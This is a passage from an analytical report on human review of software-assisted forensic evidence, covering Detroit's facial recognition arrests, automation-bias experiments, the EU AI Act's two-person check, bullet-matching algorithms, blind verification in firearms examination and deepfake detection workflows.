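The rule on the second examiner is weaker than it appears. It does not require the unit to hide the first examiner's choice or the software's score, and an examiner asked to corroborate a lead presumably knows what the lead is. The report form has a line for the name of the "peer reviewer" but no space for that person's observations, so it does not show whether the reviewer signed after a careful comparison or a glance.

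The same settlement requires a blind procedure for photo lineups. An investigator who does not know which person is the suspect must show the witness the photographs one at a time. The witness must have seen the offender in person, and nobody may mention that face recognition was used. The settlement therefore protects the witness from suggestion more than it protects the second examiner. The ACLU's *Summary of Detroit Facial Recognition Settlement Agreement (Williams v. City of Detroit)* (2024) describes the policies as "best-in-the-nation" for police forces that insist on using the technology, so probably few other forces had stricter ones at the time.

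The directive also does not require the department to measure the value of the second examiner. The department must report every week how many searches it ran, how many produced leads and how many did not. If a second examiner rejects a lead, the search presumably counts as one that produced none. Readers of the reports cannot tell whether second examiners reject one lead in five or one in a thousand, and the catch rate, c in the earlier formula, remains unknown.

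### Two arrests after the review rules began

The Williams lead escaped Detroit's review rules because it came too early. That excuse is not available for two other arrests.

In May 2019, about six weeks after the intelligence unit adopted its second-examiner procedure, Bussa was investigating an assault and theft that the victim had filmed on a phone. He sent the unit a still of the attacker's face, and the search returned Michael Oliver. The ACLU complaint does not establish whether a second examiner looked at the result, but the lead report included the warning that the new procedure required, so the procedure probably applied. A witness then picked Oliver from a lineup run by a detective who knew which photograph was his. Police held Oliver for three days, and a prosecutor dropped the charges two weeks later.

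Oliver's arms are covered in tattoos, and the man in the video had none. A second examiner who received only the still and the matching photograph might never have seen either man's arms. An examiner who also had the full video and a description of Oliver could have ruled him out quickly. Giving the first examiner more material would have helped more than adding a second examiner to the face comparison.

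In the later case, Detroit police arrested Porcha Woodruff in February 2023 for a carjacking. According to The Gander's *Woman wrongly accused of carjacking loses lawsuit against Detroit police* (2025), she was eight months pregnant and getting children ready for school when officers came to her home. She spent 10 hours in jail. The police admitted she was the wrong suspect, and prosecutors eventually dropped the charges.

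The two-level review rule was in force. The department had reissued its 2019 directive unchanged in December 2022, and it still applied in June 2023, when Williams's lawyers filed their complaint. Carjacking is a form of robbery, so the limit on types of crime allowed this search, although it would have prevented the one in the Williams case.

It is harder to establish whether the unit followed the rule. In a statement to Michigan Public's *It didn't make sense at all* (2024), the department described its policy as including "three independent sign offs", but a policy is not evidence that three people examined this lead. If they did, two examiners and a supervisor all passed a false match, and the remedy is a better comparison, probably a blind one. If they did not, the department failed to enforce its rule, and the remedy is for somebody to check that the signatures exist before a detective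 receives a name.

The error occurred during the search, when the software and then an examiner put forward the wrong woman, Woodruff. According to Insurance Journal's *Judge Dismisses Lawsuit Against Detroit Officer in Facial Recognition Arrest* (2025), police ran video from a gas station through face recognition. They then put a file photograph of Woodruff in a lineup with other women, and the victim picked her, which made the case look much stronger.

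The victim's choice depends heavily on the software's match, so the two are not independent pieces of evidence. The software had selected Woodruff from a large database because she resembled the woman in the video. If that woman was involved in the crime, a victim who remembered her face would also tend to find Woodruff the most familiar person in the lineup, whether or not Woodruff was guilty. In a lineup of six, a witness who guesses has a one in six chance of picking an innocent suspect who looks no more like the offender than the others do, but a lookalike chosen by software is more likely to be picked.

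The American Civil Liberties Union's *Woodruff v. Oliver* (2024) describes its brief to the court, which similarly argued that reliance on face recognition had tainted the investigation and that the police lacked probable cause, the legal standard for an arrest. (Oliver here is the detective, LaShauntia Oliver, not Michael Oliver.) Judge Judith Levy ruled for the detective without a trial in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Order Granting Defendant's Motion for Summary Judgment* (2025). Insurance Journal reports that Levy found the detective was not immediately aware of evidence that would have ruled Woodruff out. It also reports that Woodruff's lawyer planned to appeal. The city was no longer a defendant by then, so the ruling settled only the detective's liability and left open whether the department's review was adequate.

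To reduce this dependence, the 2024 settlement requires a supervisor to confirm that investigators have independent, reliable evidence against a suspect before they hold a photo lineup. A face recognition lead does not count as such evidence. Investigators also may not base an arrest on a lead and a lineup alone. These rules would probably have helped Woodruff more than another approval in the intelligence unit, because they require evidence that does not depend on her face. Cell phone location data, for example, could show that a lookalike was somewhere else.

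### How scores and background information change the comparison

The Detroit cases cannot show how much a score or a suspect's history influences the person who compares the faces, because nobody knows what the same examiner would have decided without them. Stewart and Kukucka tested this in 2025 with a simulated search. They recruited 156 adults in the United States through an online platform and excluded seven who guessed the purpose, which left 149. The participants were ordinary members of the public with an average age of 36. (Students took part only in a pilot, in which 91 of them rated possible images for the main experiment.)

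Each participant did two searches. In each, they saw a probe from a real criminal investigation and three candidates presented as the software's results. The researchers had actually found the candidates through an online image search for people who resembled the suspect but were presumably innocent. Participants rated how similar each candidate was to the probe, from 1 to 7, and then either picked one as the offender or answered "none of them".

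In one search, all the faces were of White men, and each candidate had a confidence score of 98, 90 or 84. The researchers shuffled the faces for each participant, so a score carried no information about the face beside it. In the other search, all the faces were of Black men, and the researchers randomly attached a piece of background information to each candidate. One had supposedly committed similar crimes and recently been paroled, one had already been in prison at the time of the crime, and one had served in the Coast Guard.

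| Information attached to the candidate | Mean similarity rating (1 to 7) | Share of wrong choices |
|---|---|---|
| Score of 98 | 4.21 | 34.5% |
| Score of 90 | 3.58 | 31.8% |
| Score of 84 | 3.20 | 33.6% |
| Similar past crimes | 3.53 | 51.2% |
| In prison at the time | 3.22 | 26.2% |
| Coast Guard service | 3.14 | 22.6% |

The scores changed how similar the faces looked to people. On average, people rated the same face about one point higher when it had a score of 98 than when it had a score of 84. This automation bias did not carry over to their decisions. Of the 110 people who chose somebody, almost equal numbers chose the candidates with the high, middle and low scores.

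The background information, by contrast, changed the ratings only slightly, and the overall difference fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.058). But it had a large effect on whom participants chose. Of the 84 who chose somebody, 43 chose the man with the criminal record, compared with about 28 expected by chance. The supposed prisoner should have been the easiest to rule out, but participants chose him slightly more often than the man from the Coast Guard. Stewart and Kukucka suspect that some participants noticed the word "prison" and missed the dates.

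The most direct danger in casework may therefore be the criminal record rather than the score, but the experiment cannot establish this because the type of information and the race of the faces changed together. Most participants were White, and people generally find faces of another race harder to compare. Harder comparisons are more open to bias, so the difference between the two searches may have come from the race of the faces.

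In the score task, the first candidate on the page always had a score of 98, the second 90 and the third 84. Part of the effect on the ratings may therefore come from position, which affected fingerprint examiners in the experiment with shuffled lists. This matters little for a laboratory that displays scores in descending order, because its examiners see both cues at once. But hiding the scores while keeping the order might leave some of the bias in place.

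Most participants paid limited attention. Of the 149, 128 made at least two errors on a six-item memory check, and the researchers kept them in the analysis. Inattention usually weakens an effect, so it probably made the bias look smaller than it was.

### Whether trained examiners would do the same

Lay participants are a reasonable stand-in for many of the people who run face searches. According to a 2023 US government report cited by Stewart and Kukucka, only 5% of the FBI agents who used face recognition had completed formal training, and untrained staff at seven federal agencies had run nearly 60,000 searches. Such users differ from the experiment's participants mainly in that they have practice and their decisions have real consequences. Practice may not help much if nobody tells them which of their past leads were wrong.

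The participants are a poorer stand-in for professional face examiners, who tend to be more cautious about declaring a match. In the experiment, 74% of participants chose an innocent man in the score task and 57% in the background task, but those rates should not be expected from a specialist unit. Training may do less to reduce susceptibility to bias than to improve accuracy, however. In the one study Stewart and Kukucka found that directly compared experts with novices, misleading information affected experienced crime scene investigators and undergraduates equally at a mock crime scene. Because that task was not face comparison, the study offers only modest support for expecting the same of face examiners.

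The effects therefore probably run in the same direction for trained examiners, but their sizes may differ. Because the experiment had no second reviewer, it cannot show how many errors a blind verifier would catch. It also cannot show how often an accurate score helps an examiner find the right person, because the real offender was never among the candidates.

Stewart and Kukucka recommend blind verification and changes to what the first examiner sees. The software could leave out criminal records, hide the scores and shuffle the candidates. Instead of hiding the scores entirely, it could reveal them after the examiner records a decision and log any change to that decision. They also suggest adding faces of people who could not have committed the crime, such as lookalikes who died before it. These would serve the same purpose as the decoys in fingerprint verification.

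### Two-person confirmation under the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, and Article 14(5) adds a two-person check for remote biometric identification, which means identifying people without their active involvement by comparing their faces or other bodily characteristics with a database. An organisation that uses such a system may not act or make a decision based on an identification unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have "separately verified and confirmed" it.

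Many of the likely users may be exempt from this rule. It does not apply to systems for law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers the two-person check disproportionate. A member state could therefore pass a law exempting its police forces, which make arrests. Private companies that search for faces would still have to follow the rule.

The rule was due to apply from 2 August 2026. An amendment known as the Digital Omnibus, which entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed this group of high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026).

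"Separately" could mean that each person makes their own check, or that each does so without knowing the other's answer. The wording supports the first meaning. Two people must each verify the identification, so a manager who countersigns without looking at the images would not satisfy the rule, but the text does not mention hiding any information from either person. Recital 73, the part of the Act's preamble that explains the rule, also supports this reading. It allows the two people to work for the same organisation and one of them to be the person operating the system, and it accepts that it may be enough for the system's logs to record the separate verifications automatically. The operator will normally have seen the software's answer, and a log entry shows that somebody confirmed a match but not what they knew beforehand.

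"Separately" in Article 14 probably means something like "independent" in OSAC's definition of verification, and so permits the second person to know the first answer. The argument for a stricter meaning is that Article 14 also names automation bias as a danger overseers should be aware of, and a second person who merely follows the first adds little protection against it. That is a good reason to hide the first answer, but it seems too weak a basis for reading such a duty into a provision whose preamble warns against unnecessary burden and delay. Detroit's three signatures would probably satisfy the provision, provided that at least two of the signatories had compared the faces themselves.

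The difference between the two readings could be large. Suppose that an examiner has a 30% chance of accepting a particular false match, a figure loosely based on the error rate for professionals. If a second examiner decides without any influence from the first, the chance that both accept it is 0.3 × 0.3, or 9%. If the second always follows the first, the chance stays at 30%, and the organisation has complied with the rule without reducing the error. A close lookalike will tend to mislead both examiners, so the chance would probably be higher than 9% even with blind checking. An organisation could get most of the available benefit by having the software withhold the first decision, the score and the candidate's history until the second person has recorded an answer, and it could use the log that the recital describes to demonstrate this.

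## Bullet comparison: checking each computed step, and hiding the first answer

A face search shows the examiner a list of candidates, but not how the software arrived at it. Software for comparing bullets can show each intermediate result as a picture or graph, which an examiner can check without much statistical training. In firearms examination, researchers have also compared second examiners who knew the first examiner's answer with those who did not.

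Most gun barrels have spiral grooves inside that make the bullet spin. The raised strips between the grooves, called lands, press into the bullet, and tiny flaws in them leave fine parallel scratches, or striations. Examiners also use "land" for the scratched strip on the bullet, and so does this section. The Ruger pistols in most of the research below have six lands, so each bullet has six scratched strips, about 2 mm wide in one pistol model. Traditionally, an examiner places two bullets under a comparison microscope, turns them to try to line up the striations, and judges by eye whether they agree well enough.

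### From a scan to a score

Hare, Hofmann and Carriquiry (2016), in *Automatic Matching of Bullet Land Impressions*, proposed a program that compares bullets in a series of separate calculations, and they published the code. They tried it on 35 bullets from ten Ruger barrels that the manufacturer had rifled one after another.

The program starts from a 3D scan of each land, which records the height of the surface at every point. The examiner can view the scan as a picture, which is the closest this process comes to looking through the microscope. The picture shows if the scan is bad or the surface is damaged, such as by pits, cracks or a piece broken off at the base.

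The program compares profiles rather than whole scans. A profile is the line of measurements from a cross-section at one height on the land. The height matters because the striations change along the bullet. When Hare and colleagues compared one land with itself, moving the cross-section by 200 micrometres reduced the longest run of matching lines from 22 to four or fewer. The marks are clearest near the base, but the base often chips, so the program starts low and moves up until two cross-sections 25 micrometres apart have a correlation of at least 0.95. On one chipped bullet it went up to 175 micrometres. Four lands never passed this test, and their pictures showed scratches running across the striations. A reviewer checks this step by seeing whether the line that marks the cross-section on the picture runs through damage.

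At each end of the profile, the surface rises into a shoulder where the groove begins. The program has to remove these shoulders because they are much bigger than the striations. It smooths the profile, finds the peak and the valley at each end, and discards everything outside the two valleys. The plot for this step shows the profile with a vertical line at each cut, which makes a misplaced groove edge easy to see. A cut too far out leaves part of the shoulder, and one too far in discards useful striations.

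The rest of the profile is still curved, because a bullet is round. The program fits a smooth curve to it and subtracts that curve, leaving the small ups and downs that make up the land's signature. Hare and colleagues considered fitting part of a perfect circle, but a plot of the remainder still showed a systematic bend, so they chose a more flexible curve. A reviewer can look for the same problem in a signature, which should vary around zero. A long slope or bow suggests a poor fit.

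To align two signatures, the program slides one along the other and calculates their correlation at each shift k. It keeps the shift with the highest value:

ccf = maximum over k of corr(X(t), Y(t + k))

X and Y are the two signatures, and t is the position along them. A cross-correlation (ccf) of 1 means the signatures have the same shape. The plot overlays the two signatures, so a reviewer can see whether they agree along their whole length or only in places.

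The program then marks the peaks and valleys and calculates the features, which include the ccf, the numbers of matching and non-matching peaks and valleys, and the longest unbroken run of matches. A plot of the marked peaks shows whether the program has smoothed the signature properly. Hare and colleagues found that noise appeared as peaks when they averaged over only five neighbouring measurements, and that real peaks vanished when they averaged over 45.

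This step also shows why a reviewer needs the plot as well as the number. Two lands from different barrels shared a run of 12 matching lines. An older rule of thumb treated four consecutive peaks, or eight lines as this program counts them, as enough for a match. In the plot, the signatures look alike in the middle but clearly differ at the outer ends.

A random forest turns the features into a score from 0 to 1. It consists of several hundred decision trees, each of which uses a series of yes-or-no questions about the features to classify a pair of lands as a "match" or "non-match". The score reflects how many trees classify the pair as a match. Hare and colleagues treated a score above 0.5 as a match, but warned that this threshold would probably be too low for a court.

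The paper's main result is that the program classified all 10,384 pairs of lands correctly, but the researchers had fitted the forest on these same pairs, and only 172 of them were real matches. When they tested each tree only on pairs held back from it, the forest missed 22.7% of the real matches and reported a false match in about 0.01% of the other pairs. On 10,731 further pairs, the forest missed 18 of 94 real matches (19%) and reported nine false matches among 10,637 non-matching pairs (0.085%). Even these pairs came from the same 35 bullets, so they do not show how the program would perform on another make of gun. Because about one true pair in five gets a low score, a low score for one pair of lands is weak evidence that the bullets came from different guns.

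The last step combines the lands. Two bullets with six lands each give 36 pairs, which the software displays as a six-by-six grid. If both bullets came from the same barrel, six cells should be bright, in a diagonal line, because each land on one bullet has one counterpart on the other. *Demonstrative Evidence and the Use of Algorithms in Jury Trials* (2023) describes averaging the six corresponding scores into a single score for the bullet. The average can hide a fault, because five pairs at 0.95 and one at 0.10 average 0.81, the same as six pairs at 0.81. The grid distinguishes a good match with one damaged or badly processed land from a uniformly mediocre match.

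### Whether the examiner should see the score first

Krishnan and Hofmann (2021), in *Hierarchical Decision Ensemble(s)*, arranged these plots into an interface for firearms examiners. It has six levels, which the examiner opens one at a time:

1. the scores for whole bullets
2. the grid of land scores for one pair of bullets
3. the aligned signatures for one pair of lands
4. the groove edges
5. the profiles side by side
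6. the two scans

Each level helps explain the one before it. An examiner who believes two bullets match can tick a box to frame the six cells that should be bright. In one example, five of the framed cells were close to 1 and the sixth was about 0.6, so the examiner knew which pair of lands to open.

The interface also has a diagnostic mode for examiners who have learned how the levels fit together. They can follow several lines of inquiry at once and open whatever they need to investigate a suspected fault. Krishnan and Hofmann intend the mode for puzzling results, such as a middling score or a low score for bullets known to match. They also intend it for evidence so poor that an examiner would call it unsuitable, because the program may still score it.

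They demonstrate the mode on two bullets from one barrel, which had unexpectedly low scores for two of the six pairs of lands that should have matched. They opened one of these pairs. Its profiles looked similar and the groove edges were in the right place, but the aligned signatures diverged over the right-hand third. The scans suggested why, as the program had cut one land near the base and the other much higher up. This did not fully explain the score, because the ccf was fairly high and the forest must have given weight to some other feature. The interface did not show which one. (A plot that explains a single output of a model might have done so.)

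In another example, the right-hand groove was missing from one profile and the signatures disagreed over the last quarter, but the score was still 0.92. A reviewer who investigates only low scores would miss such a fault.

Krishnan and Hofmann deliberately show examiners the model's scores before the scans. They considered starting with the scans, but feared that examiners would form an opinion from them and then override the model. This worry is reasonable, since practitioners tend to disregard statistical output. But showing the scores first is the opposite of hiding the first answer, and Krishnan and Hofmann accept that examiners will not judge the scans independently. They see this as an advantage, because an examiner would then need a justifiable reason to override the model. Showing the scores first also invites automation bias, since someone who has just read a high score is likely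 to find agreement in a blurred scan.

On Swofford and Champod's scale, this order gives Level 3, where the examiner forms an opinion with the output in view. The choice of order depends on whether examiners more often reject correct scores or defer to wrong ones. Krishnan and Hofmann's paper cannot settle that because it relies on psychological experiments from other settings and on worked examples, not on a trial with firearms examiners. It seems safer for the examiner to view the scans and record an opinion first, then open the levels from the top. The plots would be just as useful for finding faults, and the examiner could use any disagreement with the score to decide where to look.

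### Six sets of scans under the wrong label

*Interactive Visualization Framework for Forensic Bullet Comparisons* (Rethwisch and Hofmann, 2025) describes a newer interface that has exposed a real error. The study used 3,120 scans made in collaboration with the Houston Forensic Science Center, one for each of the six lands on 40 bullets from each of 13 Ruger barrels. The display starts with a 40-by-40 grid that compares every bullet from a barrel with every other. Clicking a cell opens the land scores, profiles, signatures and scans behind that comparison.

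In the grid for barrel D, bullets 35 to 40 matched one another but not the rest. Rethwisch and Hofmann first suspected that someone had scanned the grooves instead of the lands. They tested this by swapping in groove scans of bullets 33 to 36, two of which had scored well and served as controls. All four scored worse, so this was not the explanation. When they rescanned the lands of the same four bullets, the two problem bullets matched the others from barrel D, and the controls' scores hardly changed. The bullets were therefore the right ones, and the original scans were faulty.

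To find out where those scans came from, they compared the original scan of bullet 39 with one good bullet from each of the other 12 barrels. It matched only the bullet from barrel C, and very strongly. All six sets of scans also fitted in well with those from barrel C. Somebody had evidently filed scans of barrel C bullets under barrel D.

As with the misread browser history, a correct measurement was attached to the wrong item. Plots of the individual steps would not have revealed the error, because the scans, cuts and signatures were presumably all good. Rerunning the program would have produced the same low scores. The researchers could see the error in the grid because they had 40 bullets that they knew should match. A laboratory with one crime-scene bullet and one test bullet would have seen only a low score, and might have concluded that the bullets came from different guns. To catch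 the error, a reviewer would have had to re-examine the bullet itself and scan it again.

The developers found the fault themselves, and they are experts in the method. Neither they nor Krishnan and Hofmann report how often working examiners catch faults using these displays, so the catch rate for this kind of review is unknown. Storage is a smaller problem. The display needs 288,000 background images for each barrel, and GitHub could not hold the files for more than one barrel, but a case with two bullets would need only about 180 images.

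### When the second examiner knows the first answer

Most conclusions about bullets still come from an examiner at a microscope, and a second examiner often verifies them knowing the first one's conclusion. In 2020, Erwin Mattijssen, Cilia Witteman, Charles Berger and Reinoud Stoel published a European field study of this practice, *Cognitive biases in the peer review of bullet and cartridge case comparison casework*. (A cartridge case is the metal shell that holds the powder, and the gun marks it too.) The study used real casework to compare second examiners who knew the first conclusion with those who did not.

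Scurich and Albright (2026), in *Assessing the foundations of forensic identification evidence*, describe it as the only empirical study of verification in firearms examination. They report that the odds of disagreement were five times as high when the second examiner was blind, which means the disagreement rate was less than five times as high. If open reviewers disagreed in 10% of cases, for instance, their odds of disagreement would be 1 to 9. Five times those odds is 5 to 9, or a disagreement rate of about 36%.

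The gap was wider when the first examiner had a higher professional status than the second, such as permission to testify in court. Higher-status examiners also had a large influence on the outcome when the two discussed a case. These effects of status make deference a simpler explanation for open reviewers' more frequent agreement than the usefulness of a colleague's notes, which might direct them to real marks that they would otherwise have missed. Useful notes should help a reviewer regardless of the writer's status. Senior examiners may be right more often, but blind reviewers should then agree with them more often too, so the gap need not widen.

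The study could not show which examiner was right. As Undark (2026) reported, accuracy in real cases is very hard to measure because nobody knows the true answer. Some of the extra disagreements under blind review must have been errors by the second examiner, and others may have been differences of degree in borderline cases. The fivefold odds therefore measure how much the first answer influences the second, not how many errors a blind reviewer catches.

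### The argument that open verification is worse than none

Scurich and Albright want laboratories to abandon non-blind verification, which they call "worse than ineffective". They argue that a second examiner who knows the first conclusion tends to confirm it, errors included. The laboratory then tells a court that two examiners agreed, and the court gives the conclusion more weight than it would give one examiner's opinion. Without verification, the error would be just as likely, but the court would give it less weight.

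The main example is a 2023 proficiency test from Collaborative Testing Services, a company that sells such tests to laboratories. About 280 examiners compared four questioned bullets with bullets from a known gun. None of the four came from that gun. Three came from a single other gun, and the fourth came from an obviously different type of firearm. Examiners wrongly matched the three harder bullets to the known gun in 19.2% of their answers, and 22% of examiners made at least one false identification. Error rates on this company's firearms tests are generally 1% or less.

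The Association of Firearm and Tool Mark Examiners, the main professional body, investigated and found no mix-up of samples. Some examiners had assumed that one of the bullets must match. One believed their laboratory no longer allowed inconclusive results, so they reported the nearest definite answer. Another examiner, who had made a false identification, said a qualified colleague had verified it "independently, but not blinded" and had agreed without further discussion.

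A blind colleague would probably have had a better chance of catching that error. A colleague who resembled the other participants would have had about a one in five chance of making the same false identification, and about a four in five chance of disagreeing. That is close to the 81% of wrong exclusions that a blind second examiner was estimated to dispute in the fingerprint test. The true figure for this test may be lower, because the bullets in some kits had poorer marks than those in others, and two people working from the same misleading kit would tend to make the same mistake. A blind verifier who knew that this was a proficiency test might also have expected a match. And since at least one of the submitted answers had already passed a verifier, 19.2% is not purely the error rate of examiners working alone.

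Software can create the same expectation in casework. The National Integrated Ballistic Information Network, a United States database, compares images of cartridge cases and bullets from different incidents and reports possible links as leads. Its output includes a statement that an examiner "must" confirm the lead under a microscope. This is meant as a caution, but Scurich and Albright point out that the examiner also learns from it what to find. A verifier who can see the lead is therefore only partly blind, even if a colleague's conclusion is hidden.

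### What an open check can still catch

There is a good case for keeping some form of open review. The European study suggests that open reviewers are not wholly passive, because the odds of disagreement can be five times higher under blind review only if open reviewers sometimes disagree too.

Some errors are visible only to a reviewer who can see the whole file. The notes may not support the conclusion, an item number may be wrong, or the first examiner may have skipped a comparison. For example, a blind examiner who compared one of the scans mislabelled as barrel D with a genuine barrel D scan would have concluded that the bullets came from different guns. That conclusion would have been correct for the scans but wrong for the bullets they were supposed to show. Rethwisch and Hofmann noticed the error because they knew what the labels said and what the result should have been.

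Blind verification also takes more work, because somebody has to remove the first examiner's notes and markings, and the second examiner has to search the whole surface without knowing where the first found agreement. At the Houston Forensic Science Center, the managers of the firearms section select the cases, assign them and record both conclusions before the examiners talk. The laboratory aimed for only one blind verification a month in 2018, and its routine verifications were open.

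But an open check does not always catch an error. In 2024 the Rhode Island state crime laboratory had to deal with a false identification that three examiners had made in a real case. The two cartridge cases differed in their class characteristics, the features that a manufacturer gives to every gun of a model. As Scurich described in Scientific American, the breech, the part of the gun behind the cartridge, had left visibly different marks on the two cases, and the corners of some marks were rounded on one and square on the other. The examiners had concentrated on the few lines that did agree. The error should have been very easy for an open reviewer to find, but an outside expert found it instead.

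A second examiner can keep most of the benefits of an open check without knowing the first answer from the start. The examiner can compare the bullets blind and record a conclusion, then open the file for a technical review. Since a verifier has to examine the bullets anyway, the extra work is mainly the masking and a longer search. A laboratory without the resources to do this for every case could begin with identifications from poorly marked bullets, where a false match seems most likely.

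Scurich and Albright therefore argue persuasively that the second examiner should not see the first answer before starting verification. Calling open verification "worse than ineffective" goes further than the evidence, because no study has measured how many errors it catches or creates. A report can easily correct part of the false impression they object to by stating that the second examiner knew the first conclusion and by not calling the check independent.

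### Houston's test cases

The Houston laboratory, which serves the city's police, also runs blind tests. In a blind test, unlike a blind verification, the examiner does not know that the case is a test. *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory* (Hundl, Neuman and colleagues, 2019) describes how the laboratory's quality division invents a case, prepares evidence with a known answer, and sends it through the police property room like any other evidence.

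Between September 2015 and the end of 2018, the programme submitted 973 cases across six disciplines, including firearms, drugs, toxicology and fingerprints, and examiners completed 901 of them. The laboratory judged all 901 satisfactory, and analysts recognised 51 as tests. The totals include the firearms section's blind verifications, 40 of them completed, in which the examiners knew they were taking part. Without these, analysts recognised 51 of 861 cases, or about 6%, including three of 25 in firearms.

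Analysts recognised tests from small details. Some submission forms had handwriting too neat for a police officer, one examiner recognised a gun from the laboratory's own collection, and another thought the fired evidence looked too clean. One examiner correctly guessed that a case was a test because the gun "smelled familiar", though she had never examined it. The laboratory gave analysts a coffee-shop gift card for each test they spotted and charged them a dollar for each wrong guess, which encouraged them to report their suspicions. The count of 51 is still a minimum, because an analyst may suspect a test and say nothing.

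The programme tests the whole process, including handling and paperwork. In one case, a box was ticked on a form to request fingerprint processing of a drugs package. A supervisor and then an analyst were supposed to look for the tick, but both missed it, so the laboratory added a third check. In another case, an analyst captured only part of the text messages on a phone, and the laboratory rewrote its procedure. Evidently, a result could be satisfactory even when something had gone wrong.

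In eight of the 40 blind verifications (20%), the two firearms examiners reached different conclusions. They settled all eight by discussion, without a third examiner. This shows that a second examiner working blind often does not simply repeat the first answer. We don't know whether the discussions reached the right answer, and the influence of senior examiners in the European study is a reason for caution. We also can't tell how much the blinding added, because Hundl and colleagues give no matching figure for the laboratory's open verifications.

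Neuman, Hundl and colleagues (2022), in *Blind testing in firearms*, report the firearms tests up to June 2021. There were 51 cases, a number that matches the recognised tests only by coincidence. The examiners made no false identifications and no false eliminations (conclusions that two items came from different guns). But they often reached no definite conclusion:

| Evidence and true answer | Comparisons | Correct | Inconclusive | Wrong |
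|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bullets, same gun | 192 | 83 | 109 | 0 |
| Bullets, different guns | 72 | 13 | 59 | 0 |
| Cartridge cases, same gun | 194 | 184 | 10 | 0 |
| Cartridge cases, different guns | 71 | 24 | 47 | 0 |

The laboratory counted inconclusive results as satisfactory if they were technically sound. This is defensible, because it had deliberately included poorly marked bullets and guns of the same model. But a very cautious laboratory could pass nearly every test this way. Examiners reached inconclusive results on 82% of the comparisons of bullets from different guns, and in a real case such a result would leave an innocent person's gun under suspicion.

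The tests also cannot separate the first examiner's work from the second's, since every reported conclusion was one that two examiners had agreed on. For a rough idea of what single examiners might have done, there is *Accuracy of comparison decisions by forensic firearms examiners*, in which 173 examiners made 8,640 difficult comparisons with nobody to verify them. They made false identifications in 0.656% of bullet comparisons and 0.93% of cartridge case comparisons from different guns. With those rates, one examiner working alone would make about one false identification in Houston's 143 comparisons of items from different guns:

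72 × 0.00656 + 71 × 0.0093 ≈ 1.1

If errors were independent, the chance of seeing none would be about one in three. So a laboratory with no second examiner might well record no false identifications, as Houston did.

The absence of false eliminations in Houston's 386 same-gun comparisons is more surprising. At the same study's false-elimination rates of 2.87% for bullets and 1.87% for cartridge cases, there would have been about nine. The second examiner may have caught some, but the laboratory's reluctance to eliminate anything is at least as likely an explanation.

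Another weakness is that the managers of the firearms section prepared or checked the evidence and then judged the results. A Dutch programme kept these roles further apart. *A part-declared blind testing program in firearms examination*, by Kerkhoff, Stoel and colleagues, describes how the national police, under a university's supervision, created 21 cartridge case tests in 2015 and 2016 and submitted them to the Netherlands Forensic Institute as real cases.

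To measure how well the second examiner catches errors, Houston would have to record the first examiner's conclusion in every test case before verification, and count how many wrong conclusions the second examiner changed. With about one firearms test a month, and perhaps one false identification to catch every five years, a single laboratory would need decades to produce a useful estimate. Several laboratories could produce one sooner by pooling their tests, with some of the verifications blind and some open.

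## Deepfake detection: keeping the decision with the examiner

A deepfake is an image, video or sound recording in which software has generated or replaced somebody's face, voice or words. Detectors check for the traces this leaves, such as an edge where a new face meets the old head, lighting that does not match the rest of the frame, or unnatural blinking. A firearms examiner who doubts a computed score can look at the bullet under the microscope again, but a video examiner often cannot check a score by eye, because a good forgery may leave nothing that a person can see.

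A research group at the University of Magdeburg in Germany has worked out how a laboratory could use deepfake detectors and still leave the conclusion to a person. Krätzer, Siegel and colleagues (2023) point out in *Human-in-control and quality assurance aspects for a benchmarking framework* that human control has long been a strict requirement in forensics. The group splits the analysis into small, documented operations and treats a detector's score as one finding among several.

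### A process divided into steps

Kraetzer, Siegel and colleagues (2022), in *Process-Driven Modelling of Media Forensic Investigations*, build on a guideline for computer forensics that Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) last revised in 2011. It divides the work into six phases:

- Strategic preparation covers everything done before there is a case, including choosing tools, training and testing models, and training staff.
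- Operational preparation starts when a case arrives. The examiner selects a prepared procedure and loads its settings.
- Data gathering secures the evidence.
- Data investigation extracts the material that matters.
- Data analysis examines it in detail and relates findings from different sources to one another.
- Documentation runs alongside the other phases and ends with the report. The group adds a loop from the report back to strategic preparation, so that problems in one case can change the procedure for the next.

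Splitting the preparation in two is especially useful to a reviewer because the laboratory chooses its detectors, weights and threshold before seeing the evidence. The reviewer can then compare the settings used in the case with those on file. Under the model, an examiner can still adjust settings to circumstances such as the recording device or the lighting. Those adjustments deserve the closest scrutiny because the examiner makes them already knowing about the case.

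Within the phases, each operation is a separate block with a name, a documented function and fixed connections for input, output, parameters and logs. A block that uses machine learning has a fifth connection, for the trained model. Everything that passes between blocks belongs to one of eight data types. Siegel, Krätzer and colleagues (2022) introduced these types in *Forensic data model for artificial intelligence based media forensics* to make the decisions of systems that use machine learning easier to trace. The last column of this table gives examples of checks that the types make possible.

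| Data type | Example for a suspect video | What a second person could check |
|---|---|---|
| Digital input data | The video as received | Whether the right file entered the analysis |
| Processed media data | Cropped pictures of the eyes | Whether the crops contain the eyes |
| Contextual data | Recording device, resolution, lighting | Whether anyone tested the detector on such material |
| Parameter data | Crop size, threshold | Whether the settings match the prepared procedure |
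| Examination data | Measurements and scores | Whether the measurements fit the pictures |
| Model data | The trained classifier | Whether it is the version that the laboratory tested |
| Log data | System messages, memory use | Whether the software ran properly |
| Chain of custody and report data | Hash values, time stamps, notes for the report | Whether the file changed, and whether the report fits the findings |

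One of the group's detectors examines blinking. The software finds the face and marks six points around each eye: p1 and p4 at the corners, p2 and p3 on the upper lid, and p6 and p5 below them on the lower lid. It then calculates the eye aspect ratio (EAR) for each frame:

EAR = (|p2 − p6| + |p3 − p5|) / (2 × |p1 − p4|)

If an eye is 30 pixels wide and the lids are 9 pixels apart at both places, the ratio is 18/60, or 0.30. When the lids close to 3 pixels apart, the ratio falls to 0.10, so a blink appears as a dip in the curve. The software summarises the curves for both eyes in 120 features, and a classifier uses them to produce a result.

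A second examiner who has the intermediate files can pick a frame, measure the eye and check the recorded ratio. If the software has placed a point on the eyebrow, the examiner can see the error in the frame. An examiner who has only the final result can do little more than run the program again.

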